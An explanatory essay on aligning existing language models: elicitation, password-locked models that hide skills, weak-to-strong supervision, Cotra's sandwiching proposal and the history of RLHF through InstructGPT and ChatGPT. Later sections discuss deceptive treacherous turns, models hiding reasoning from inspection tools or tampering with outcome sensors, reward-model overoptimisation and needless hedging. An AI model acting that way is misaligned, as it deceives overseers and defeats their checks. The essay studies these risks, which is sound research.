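# Aligning existing AI models without making them more capable

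## Capability, alignment and the gap between them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Some alignment researchers work on existing models rather than build larger ones. They try to change how a trained model behaves by writing better instructions, training it a little further, or helping people supervise it. A model that follows instructions well is safer than one that ignores them, but it is also a better product, so it can be hard to tell whether a project has made AI safer, more capable or both.

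The usual definition, on which an aligned system does what its developers intend, makes alignment harder to separate from capability. The developers of a chess program intend it to win, so a stronger program counts as better aligned, though hardly anyone would call work on a faster search algorithm alignment research. Many researchers therefore prefer a narrower definition, on which alignment concerns what a system is trying to do and capability concerns how well it can do it. This distinction has some practical meaning for language models, because developers build them in two stages that do quite different things.

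### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function; OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. During pretraining, a computer runs the function on text from an enormous collection, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The result is called a base model, and the total number of arithmetic operations the process takes is called training compute.

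A base model is trained only to continue text. Given the line "Write a poem about the sea", it may write a poem, or it may add four more exercises as if the line came from a worksheet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that even the base version of GPT-4 did not readily follow instructions.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue to adjust the model's parameters on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, the answers are scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A computer program can score answers to arithmetic or coding tasks. For most requests only people can judge the answers, and people are slow, so developers use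 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask raters which of several answers is better, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and use it to score answers in bulk. The main model therefore learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement.

This takes little compute compared with pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after the initial training and found that any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

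### What a model can do and what it does

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers make a programme of aligning existing models. She illustrated the need for this work with the example of GPT-3 giving health advice. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, and its answers to some prompts suggested that it could use this material. Cotra thought its best advice might well be better than what a sick person would get from strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But a plain question tended to get the sort of reply that one of those strangers might have written. The model was working as trained, since its training data were full of forum posts and a forum post is a likely continuation of a question about a rash.

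A model can thus give a bad answer for two reasons. It may lack the knowledge, in which case the remedy is more training or a larger successor. Or it may have knowledge that the prompt and its training so far have failed to bring out. Elicitation means bringing that knowledge out, by prompting, fine-tuning or other means. This is harder in the health case because a person with less medical knowledge than the model cannot easily tell whether its advice is the best it could give.

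*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines the distinction more exactly. A model exhibits a capability if it produces good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the skill. If the task is to translate single words from French into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. Under this definition, one reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but no number of failed prompts can show that it lacks one.

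The same researchers then tested how well fine-tuning can recover a skill that a model has but does not show. They hid skills by training models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor code of one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skills without the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no good demonstrations, also recovered most of the performance in many cases, if the model's initial attempts were not too poor.

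One example cannot teach a model to program, so any programming skill that appears after one example must have been in the model already. This is a clear case of elicitation. At the other extreme, Greenblatt and colleagues treat very large fine-tuning runs as teaching. They cite a project that, by Davidson and colleagues' estimate, used about 10% of the original training compute to fine-tune a model on cleaned scientific and mathematical text. There is no agreed line between elicitation and teaching. The password experiments also had an advantage that real cases lack, because the researchers had put the hidden skill there themselves and knew how good it was. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the researchers could not recover the full performance, however many demonstrations they used. This limit matters for any skill in which the model surpasses its human teachers.

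### Two readings of raw capability

When people say that a project left a model's raw capability unchanged, they may mean either of two things by "raw capability". It can be the model's scale, measured in parameters or pretraining compute, or the highest score the model could reach on a task if it made full use of its knowledge and skill.

Defining capability by model size is reasonable, because studies of scaling have found a strong relation between training compute and general ability. Davidson and colleagues call compute a good proxy for capability for this reason. The definition is also easy to apply. If nobody has enlarged the model or pretrained it further, its capability in this sense has not changed.

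But performance can change a lot while the proxy stays the same. Davidson and colleagues measured this with a technique's compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C uses the technique, and an unaided model would need an estimated compute C′ to do equally well, the gain is C′ divided by C. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 had taken roughly 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. The estimates are rough because they rely on other people's published results, and most of the gains hold only in particular domains, whereas extra pretraining tends to help in all of them. Later work on step-by-step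 reasoning gives stronger evidence that a model of fixed size can become more capable.

Toolformer is also hard to classify under the best-performance reading. Its calculator does part of the job, as the dictionary does in the translation prompt. The arithmetic could count as the work of the model alone or of the model plus the calculator, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system, so a project that adds tools should state where it draws that boundary.

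Measuring the best performance a model could reach is harder still, because testers only see the performance their own set-up produced. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute, showed how much the set-up matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six leading models far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly, without retraining them.

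| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (points on the test's own scale) |

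Gains varied widely around the averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Some of the gain also came from generous scoring, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told after each attempt whether it was correct, and 8.3 when they were not. Even so, testing these models at the usual budget would have underestimated their ability in mathematics. The flat result on HealthBench also does not establish that the models were already giving the best medical advice they could. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains may reflect their own procedure and that a different one might draw out more, so every measured score is a lower bound.

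The size reading is easy to check but misses much of what people care about. The best-performance reading is more relevant, but nobody can measure it directly, and it risks being circular. If light training raises a score, a defender can always reply that the model already had the ability, and then no such training could ever count as adding capability. The reply needs independent support, such as a prompt that already brought the skill out, or training so slight that it could not have taught it. The difference may not matter much to someone worried about misuse, because a dangerous skill that becomes easy to reach is a problem whether the training added it or uncovered it.

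### Measuring how much of the gap training closes

Researchers can measure elicitation in some experiments. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to know what happens when a supervisor knows less than the model it supervises, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and recorded its accuracy, which they call the weak performance. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's answers, which were often wrong. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to get the strong ceiling, which they take to represent "everything the strong model knows". They hoped that the small model's answers would be enough to train the student, because the teacher only has to bring out knowledge that the student already has from pretraining.

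The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as a fraction, which in plain words is:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 64.6%. The student has gained 4.6 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.23. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The scores here are invented, but 0.23 is a real result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this was the best PGR two of them achieved in seven days of tuning four earlier methods on the task of predicting which chat answer people prefer.

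PGR has to be read alongside the scores used to calculate it, because the same 4.6 points would give a PGR of 0.46 if the ceiling were 70% instead of 80%. The ceiling is the result of one training method, so a better method could exceed it and give a PGR above 1. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, and for health advice or a long piece of research, these may not exist in a form that a computer can check.

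### Side effects and costs

A capabilities externality is an increase in general AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced the term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* by comparing three models. Model B improves on model A only in a safety measure, while model C improves in both safety and general ability, and it is unclear whether C makes the world safer. They counted some human-feedback training as a likely source of externalities because users prefer smarter models.

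The opposite worry is the alignment tax, which is the performance or money that developers give up to make a model aligned. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the base model's score on a set of general tests minus the score after safety training, so a fall from 70 to 67 is a tax of 3 points. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the loss of reasoning performance compared with the same model just before safety training. The two baselines can give different values for the same model.

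*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. But a tax is not inevitable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small models worse on one set of tests but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and usefulness together in each case, without assuming a loss.

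A capability externality and a negative alignment tax both appear as a higher general benchmark score after alignment training, so one cannot tell from the score whether the training taught the model something new or only got it to use abilities it already had.

### Three questions

Cotra's proposal listed three features that should distinguish alignment work on existing models from ordinary product development, and each can be rephrased as a question about any such project.

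If raw capability means size, parameter counts and pretraining compute are enough to show whether it stayed fixed. If it means the model's best performance, the project needs some evidence that the model could already do the task in question.

For alignment research, a problem is hard when good supervision is scarce, whether or not the task would tax a clever person. The typical hard problem is a fuzzy task, one with no simple automatic measure of success, such as giving advice. It is harder still when the model knows more than the people who judge it. A task that a program can score, however demanding, gives little practice at supervising such tasks.

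A fix that depends on the quirks of one task or model may be commercially valuable but no help with the next model. Researchers usually check whether a method is general with a held-out test, which they set aside while developing the method and use only afterwards. Burns and colleagues held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks to see whether methods tuned on smaller models and other tasks would still work.

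## The 2021 proposal to align narrowly superhuman models

Cotra made her proposal in a March 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She wrote mainly for people who feared that advanced AI might one day cause a catastrophe. She thought they had too little practice for their eventual task of supervising systems more capable than almost everyone at almost everything. Some did theoretical work, and others studied misbehaviour in small artificial games. Working with large language models was closer to that task, because a model such as GPT-3 might already contain more knowledge about some subjects than the people training it had.

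Cotra calls a model narrowly superhuman if it beats some group of people at some task, or could do so with the right training. The group might be workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so GPT-3 did not have to outdo doctors to qualify in health advice. Cotra did not claim the idea as hers alone, since people at OpenAI and DeepMind had thought along similar lines.

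### The project formula

A project begins with the choice of a task, and some tasks at which models excel are unsuitable. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. But a computer can tell who won a game of Go, and training on wins and losses is enough to bring out the program's full strength. Cotra wanted fuzzy tasks instead, such as summarising or writing stories, and some evidence that the model could do much better at them than the reference group. The researchers then have three jobs:

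1. Reward learning. They look for a training procedure with which the reference group can train the model to do the task better than the group could do it, and ideally better than the group could judge unaided. The procedure must not rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, because it would then fail on the next subject.
2. Scalability. They show, by argument or experiment, that the people would not have to do much more work if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each answer took 10 or 100 times longer to judge.
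3. Interpretability and robustness. They try to understand how the trained model behaves and remove any faults that have crept in, such as lying.

Cotra knew of no project that had done all of this. The closest was OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, in which a model trained with human feedback wrote better summaries than the people who had written the posts and supplied the example summaries. She thought it did a little of the other two tasks and an easier version of the reward-learning task, since the raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one. The researchers also found a problem of the kind that robustness work is meant to catch. When they trained the model too hard against the reward model, it produced repetitive and offensive summaries, so they had to add a penalty for straying too far from the human examples.

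### What counts as such a project

The less obvious it is how to train the model for the task, the better a project fits Cotra's proposal. She thought researchers should probably fine-tune an existing model with well over a billion parameters, after noticing that it has some knowledge or skill it does not use. Cotra wrote, "If you're making the model larger, it doesn't count," so training GPT-4, which came later, would not have qualified. She excluded scaling to make clear that people could do this kind of work without scaling models, not because she thought scaling was always bad.

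The project should also depend on human judgement. If researchers can reach superhuman performance without any human feedback or demonstrations, the task was probably not fuzzy enough. Self-driving cars mostly failed this test. Their object recognition was trained on labelled data, and simple measurements such as distance to other cars or smoothness of acceleration seemed adequate for training the driving itself.

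Finally, the trained model should be useful, because a task that nobody cares about is probably too easy to be good practice. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, read a draft and worried that this requirement would draw researchers into product engineering. Getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of work specific to medicine, and he doubted that much of it would teach anyone about alignment. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a check on whether researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip turning the model into a finished product.

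The rule about size fixes only the number of parameters. Cotra's stated purpose, however, was to realise a model's potential without raising it, which is closer to measuring capability by the best performance a model can reach. Applying that measure requires evidence that the model already has the ability, and the evidence for GPT-3 was only suggestive.

Abram Demski, also at MIRI, described two possibilities in the comments on the essay. GPT-3 might represent medical facts separately from the mistakes people make about them, and add the mistakes when it imitates a forum user. Training could then bring out the facts. Or it might store true and false statements without distinguishing them, in which case training would have to supply the truth and the project would be teaching the model medicine. Demski guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. In reply, Cotra restated her aim as finding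 areas where a model seems to perform poorly mostly because it is misaligned, not because it lacks capability, and conceded that both terms are fuzzy.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed an experiment to go a step beyond the summarisation work. She called it sandwiching because the model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group trains the model, with whatever help the researchers can devise, and tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

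In her coding example, researchers first use demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers to fine-tune a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. This shows what the model can do under good supervision. The researchers then look for a way for people who cannot program, or could not solve the puzzles, to train a model to the same standard. For long answers to questions about economics or physics, experts set the standard and people who know very little about the subject try to match it. For translation between English and French, people fluent in both languages set the standard. It is then matched, if possible, by people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary.

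Cotra expected supervisors to get help in several ways. Other models could explain technical terms to them, or find and summarise relevant papers. Researchers could break a problem into parts and share them among many people. The model itself could explain its answers in simpler terms. Researchers would also have to train their workers and learn to separate good judgements from mistakes.

In sandwiching, researchers train the coding model without the programmers' help, although a company that wanted a good model would hire them. This restriction imitates a future in which a model surpasses every expert. All its supervisors would then be in the position of the people who cannot program, and no one could check their work. Today the experts still exist, so researchers can keep them out of the training and bring them in afterwards to judge the result. Flying instructors do something similar when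 they block a student's view out of the cockpit, so that the student has to fly by instruments while the instructor can still see where the plane is going.

The experts have to stay out of the training completely, and none of their data can enter it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the essay, stressed this requirement and expected many readers to miss it. Cotra agreed that she should have emphasized it more. The model the experts trained also has to be better than one trained with ordinary feedback from the non-experts. Otherwise, the experiment cannot show whether a cleverer method helps. If the expert-trained model is better, researchers can measure progress as they would calculate a PGR, with the result of ordinary non-expert feedback as the floor and the expert-trained model as the ceiling.

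Some tasks have no agreed experts to check the raters against. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought that people broadly agree on what makes medical advice good, but that experts on morality would disagree with one another. If the raters mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support a right to it, their disagreement does not show that the raters made a mistake.

Sandwiching also stops working once a model surpasses everyone. Cotra had some tentative ideas for that stage, using the example of a model that picks stocks better than the best hedge-fund analysts. Researchers could give the best available tools to analysts and ordinary people, and see whether the two groups train models that behave alike. They could compare the model with one trained on actual share prices over the following year. Or they could inspect the model's internal workings, perhaps after practising on AlphaGo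 Zero to see whether professional players could learn anything new about Go. She did not want to rely on outcomes for long, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them.

Cotra also hoped that methods which worked in sandwiching experiments would keep working as models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had read the draft, thought this needed a great deal of qualification. He thought a method might work only while the model is too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or only while training applies little pressure. It might also fail once the model's own actions change the situations it meets. Researchers who reported a success would have to list the conditions it might have depended on, and someone would have to recheck each one for a stronger system.

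### How the work differs from making products

Cotra herself raised the concern that this work can sound like what an AI company would do anyway to make money, and she responded by describing three differences between the two.

One distinction Cotra drew was based on model size. A company can often improve its results most cheaply by scaling the model up, whereas her projects would make a model of a given size more helpful. This distinction is easy to check but weak. Cotra recommended fine-tuning to researchers partly because it is cheap, which also makes it attractive to companies. A company that has just paid for a large model also has good reason to get as much out of it as possible before paying for the next one.

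Her argument about difficulty is better. Other things being equal, a company picks the easiest tasks that pay. It will favour tasks where imitating people is good enough to make a profit, or where most of the training feedback can be automated, as when a sensor detects whether a robot's arm ended up in the right place. No company would make its own training harder by replacing its programmers with people who cannot program. But the argument holds only if the company can find qualified people it can afford. Once a model surpasses them, the company has the same problem as the alignment researcher, and a financial reason to solve it.

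Cotra also expected companies to care less about general and scalable methods. They would use hard-coded rules and tricks specific to one domain, as makers of self-driving cars did. They would rarely look for a technique that also worked on a model 100 times bigger, because a car's vision system doesn't need to grow past a certain size. This was a fair description of specialised products, which by her account took up much of the commercial money in AI at the time. The rest went mostly into scaling large general models. Her argument is weaker for these, because customers bring a general-purpose chatbot every kind of request and its maker expects to replace the model with a larger one before long. Methods that carry over to new tasks and models save such a company money. Of the three contrasts, only the deliberately handicapped supervision still seems like something the company would not pay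 for.

### Looking good and being good

Cotra suggested that, as an informal sign of success, people who understand machine learning well should be impressed that the researchers got the model to do the task at all. Wentworth thought this was a poor guide. Training on human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the raters. If the researchers also use human feedback to judge the finished model, they cannot detect answers that look good but are wrong, because the testers share the raters' blind spots. Wentworth considered any version of the programme that measured success entirely by human feedback to be doomed, and possibly harmful. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations and attract investors, since their outputs would have been optimised to impress people.

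He made an exception for sandwiching, where experts who took no part in the training can catch what the raters missed, and called it the most promising part of the essay. But he thought there was an 80% chance that, without major conceptual progress, nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that carried over between domains. As evidence, he gave the example of a business owner who knows what they want but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. In his view, they usually end up with a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert on contracts would write, even though people have had centuries to fix this.

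Cotra replied that researchers had not yet tried very hard, and that nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that AI might make possible a remedy that is too expensive for businesses. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert, and a very large team of assistants, each working briefly on a small part of the question, might replace that year of study. Wentworth observed that this assumes the problem can be broken into small parts, and they disagree mainly about that assumption. His examples are good evidence against an easy solution, but weaker evidence on whether help can close part of the gap, which a sandwiching experiment could measure.

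### Deception, and what MIRI's researchers wanted instead

The most serious objection concerned the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because it recognises that it is being trained, then does harm later when it has the chance. People who practised on GPT-3 might not encounter this until too late. Cotra accepted this as a weakness of the projects she had suggested, but answered that no other line of research tackled the problem as practically, and that a significant part of the total risk came from more mundane failures. She also thought that milder forms of deception would probably appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them. This last reply is the strongest, but it depends on people recognising the milder forms when they see them.

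Yudkowsky and Hubinger both wanted researchers to look inside the models. The health example interested Yudkowsky because nobody could find the medical knowledge in GPT-3 or make the model apply it. He had more hope for attempts to do that than for new ways of influencing the model from outside. He thought tools that revealed a model's reasoning might at least give a few warnings, but he expected the warnings to stop once a model could hide its thoughts, and he feared that developers in a race would ignore them.

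Hubinger thought it was already too late if a model was actively trying to fool the tools. He wanted to use them earlier, to design training that never produces such a model. Cotra was wary of training models to look good under inspection, because this could make the tools unreliable. Hubinger considered the risk manageable because he thought the training process itself was too simple to trick a careful overseer.

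Hubinger also proposed the more direct goal of getting language models to answer questions honestly and to the best of their ability. This fitted theoretical work by Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's summarisation project, on getting a model to reveal everything it knows. Cotra feared that researchers working on honesty would focus on falsehoods that people can easily spot and neglect cases where the model knows more than people do. She also thought few people understood Christiano's theory well enough to design tests of it, and that the theory might change considerably within a year or two. Hubinger found the point about easy falsehoods convincing, but suspected someone could find a better framing than either of theirs.

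The two were friendlier to the proposal than Cotra had expected. In her draft, she predicted that most MIRI researchers would find the work unpromising or harmful. She replaced this by describing Yudkowsky's view as "cautious relative optimism", and he endorsed that description. He said that if Open Philanthropy turned down a proposal as good as the summarisation work, he would approach other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it. He mainly advised describing the problem precisely and leaving the method open, because 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well.

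### Would companies do it anyway?

If useful AI is profitable, donors and idealistic researchers might do more good elsewhere. Cotra guessed that all projects built on human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while other alignment research received tens of millions. She thought that little of the money for demonstrations and feedback went to methods for exceeding human judgement. Her evidence that motives mattered was that Christiano had led the summarisation work because he was concerned about long-term risk. She thought a paper of similar scale and quality would probably have taken at least another year to appear without him.

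Yudkowsky strongly agreed with this part of the draft, but Hubinger was less sure about some of the benefits. Cotra had argued that the work would build practical know-how, such as how to choose and train raters, and would give people better AI assistants before more dangerous systems arrived. Hubinger thought both were reasonably likely to happen by default. Cotra agreed, and said she was counting on the work happening sooner. Without a push from people concerned about long-term risk, she expected a delay of a couple more years and less work in total. Speeding up the research is a more modest benefit than producing research that would otherwise never happen.

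### Would it speed up AI?

Cotra's projects would show that existing models could do more than people realised, which might persuade investors to pay for larger ones. She roughly estimated that spending on AI as a whole, at tens of billions of dollars a year, was about 100 times the spending on the kind of alignment work she proposed. Each extra dollar spent on alignment would therefore have to attract about $100 of additional AI investment for both to grow by the same proportion. She thought this unlikely, because investors were already excited and companies were already trying to excite them further. She also pointed out that some of the researchers would replace people who would have done similar work for profit, and that their results might shift money from scaling to fine-tuning.

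The calculation compares percentages, so it will persuade only someone who thinks that 0.5% more alignment research makes up for 0.5% more AI. It also describes the average dollar, while the worry is about a rare demonstration that changes many investors' minds at once. Ben Pace, who chose the essay to be featured on the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He thought that people concerned about AI risk had previously had effects far out of proportion to their numbers, on the order of 100 to 1. Cotra conceded that an exciting demonstration was much more likely to attract investment than a written argument, and that this reduced her enthusiasm somewhat. The best later test of her estimate is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning a model with human feedback.

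### Why not concentrate on preventing bad behaviour?

Some of Cotra's critics would have preferred researchers to work on stopping models from lying or using racist slurs, since this is more clearly connected to safety and sounds less like product development. Cotra wanted more of both kinds of work, but doubted that preventing such behavior should take priority. Most work on reliability does not help researchers learn how to supervise models on tasks that are too hard for the supervisors. Reliability was also already a larger academic field.

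She also thought companies had more reason to pay for reliability, because customers will not buy a product that keeps failing. Tasks that are hard to supervise are easier to avoid, since a company can choose a market where experts are plentiful or a computer can score the results. This argument is sound for faults that customers notice, but it does not cover the faults that sandwiching is meant to expose, which customers cannot see, such as confident medical advice that is subtly wrong.

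### From essay to funding

When the essay came out, Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to fund such work, but within the year its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* made techniques for enhancing human feedback one of its research directions. Asya Bergal posted the call to LessWrong on 28 October as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) and listed Cotra as a co-author of the part on human feedback. In that part, Cotra and her colleagues asked especially for projects in which non-experts evaluate work that takes expertise, such as legal or medical advice, programming or physics. They also wanted systematic studies of how much performance improves as people put in more labour.

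In a 2022 essay, Cotra argued that if developers trained powerful systems with fairly naive safety measures, the likely result was a full-blown AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had given up on her earlier proposal, she replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching". She had deliberately assumed naive methods in the essay, and thought that more careful ones could make a significant difference. Researchers could use sandwiching experiments to test such methods, including debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge.

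A reviewer who returned to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* about 20 months after its publication found little sandwiching work, although a small industry had grown up around fine-tuning language models with human feedback for other purposes. The reviewer thought researchers had little interest in handicapping a model to understand it better. This is one person's impression, but it fits Cotra's argument that deliberately difficult supervision has little commercial appeal.

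## Human feedback, from InstructGPT to ChatGPT

After OpenAI's summarisation project, some members of Christiano's team began applying the same method to the requests that customers sent to GPT-3, and named the resulting models InstructGPT. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in a similar way, and analysts at UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. Alignment work on models of a fixed size had led to a very successful product, and people worried about AI risk began to argue about whether the work had done more harm than good.

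### How RLHF works

Researchers originally developed RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI applied it to almost any request a customer might type. OpenAI tested how well candidates could recognise harmful or sensitive material, then hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

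The contractors began by writing good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Customers had typed some of these prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The contractors made up others, because at first few people gave GPT-3 direct instructions. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

Writing answers is slow, and a model that only imitates its teachers is unlikely to do much better than they do. So the contractors also ranked answers that the models had written, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used the pairs to train the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

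probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices more probable. Those choices were not very consistent, as two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on about 72% of the time.

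The reinforcement learning itself used about 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels. An algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model's parameters to raise its scores from the reward model. Without some restraint, a model trained like this drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, as happened with the repetitive summaries in the earlier project. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the one that imitated the contractors:

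reward = reward model's score − β × log(answer's probability now ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. An answer that is as likely as before gets no penalty, and an answer that has become ten times as likely gets one of 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the sort that the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

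### What the training changed

OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The contractors preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. They preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Much of this gain came from eliciting skills GPT-3 already had. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a request to make GPT-3 behave like an assistant. With the best text they found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%, so a prompt alone closed part of the gap. GPT-3 could also answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages, but only with careful prompting. InstructGPT did both more readily, although over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little concerned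 code. Training had evidently made these existing skills easier to use.

The training also took little compute. Reinforcement learning on the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing a million billion operations a second for a day.) The researchers concluded that, at least for their customers, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Cotra had expected companies to find scaling the cheaper way to improve their results, but a company's own researchers reported the opposite. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog note from soon after the release, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities, because it gave equal performance with about 100 times fewer parameters.

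That description is too generous, because the small model caught up only in the raters' preferences. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 model of the same size, though the larger InstructGPT models improved. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT invented material about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

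The raters' feedback had at least one bad effect. When a researcher asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told the raters to reward humility about what one knows. Wentworth complains that human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the raters, and this is a harmless example, which was easy to catch because the right answer is obvious.

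Reinforcement learning also imposed an "alignment tax" on InstructGPT, which then scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model continued to train on ordinary prediction, reduced the losses on every test. It lifted the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and raters liked the answers about as much as before, but the model still trailed GPT-3 in translation and reading comprehension. A larger β worked less well, since it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing in pretraining text slightly complicates defining capability by scale, because it adds a small amount of pretraining, though no parameters.

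Most of the requests were fuzzy tasks. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for the classification and question answering that academic tests favour. When OpenAI instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. But the project avoided the difficulty that mattered most to Cotra. The researchers generally told the contractors to skip any evaluation for which they lacked the expertise, whereas a sandwiching experiment would keep those tasks. They acknowledged that they were not directly addressing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

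Within that limit, the method worked on models of very different sizes, and raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. In a separate check, reward models trained on ratings from four groups of contractors predicted a fifth group's choices with 70% accuracy, compared with 72% for the original four.

### The argument over ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his part in this history. He had never thought simple RLHF would be enough. He expected it to struggle where people cannot evaluate the consequences of a model's actions, and where a treacherous turn does harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, but before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway, so they took no interest in how it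 might fail later.

In his view, someone had to build the basic solution before people could work productively on the harder problems. It is hard to interest researchers in a speculative flaw of a method nobody has tried, especially while models are failing in plainer ways. A working system also lets them test their predictions about what will go wrong. More ambitious schemes such as debate need the same machinery, because they too learn a reward from costly human judgement.

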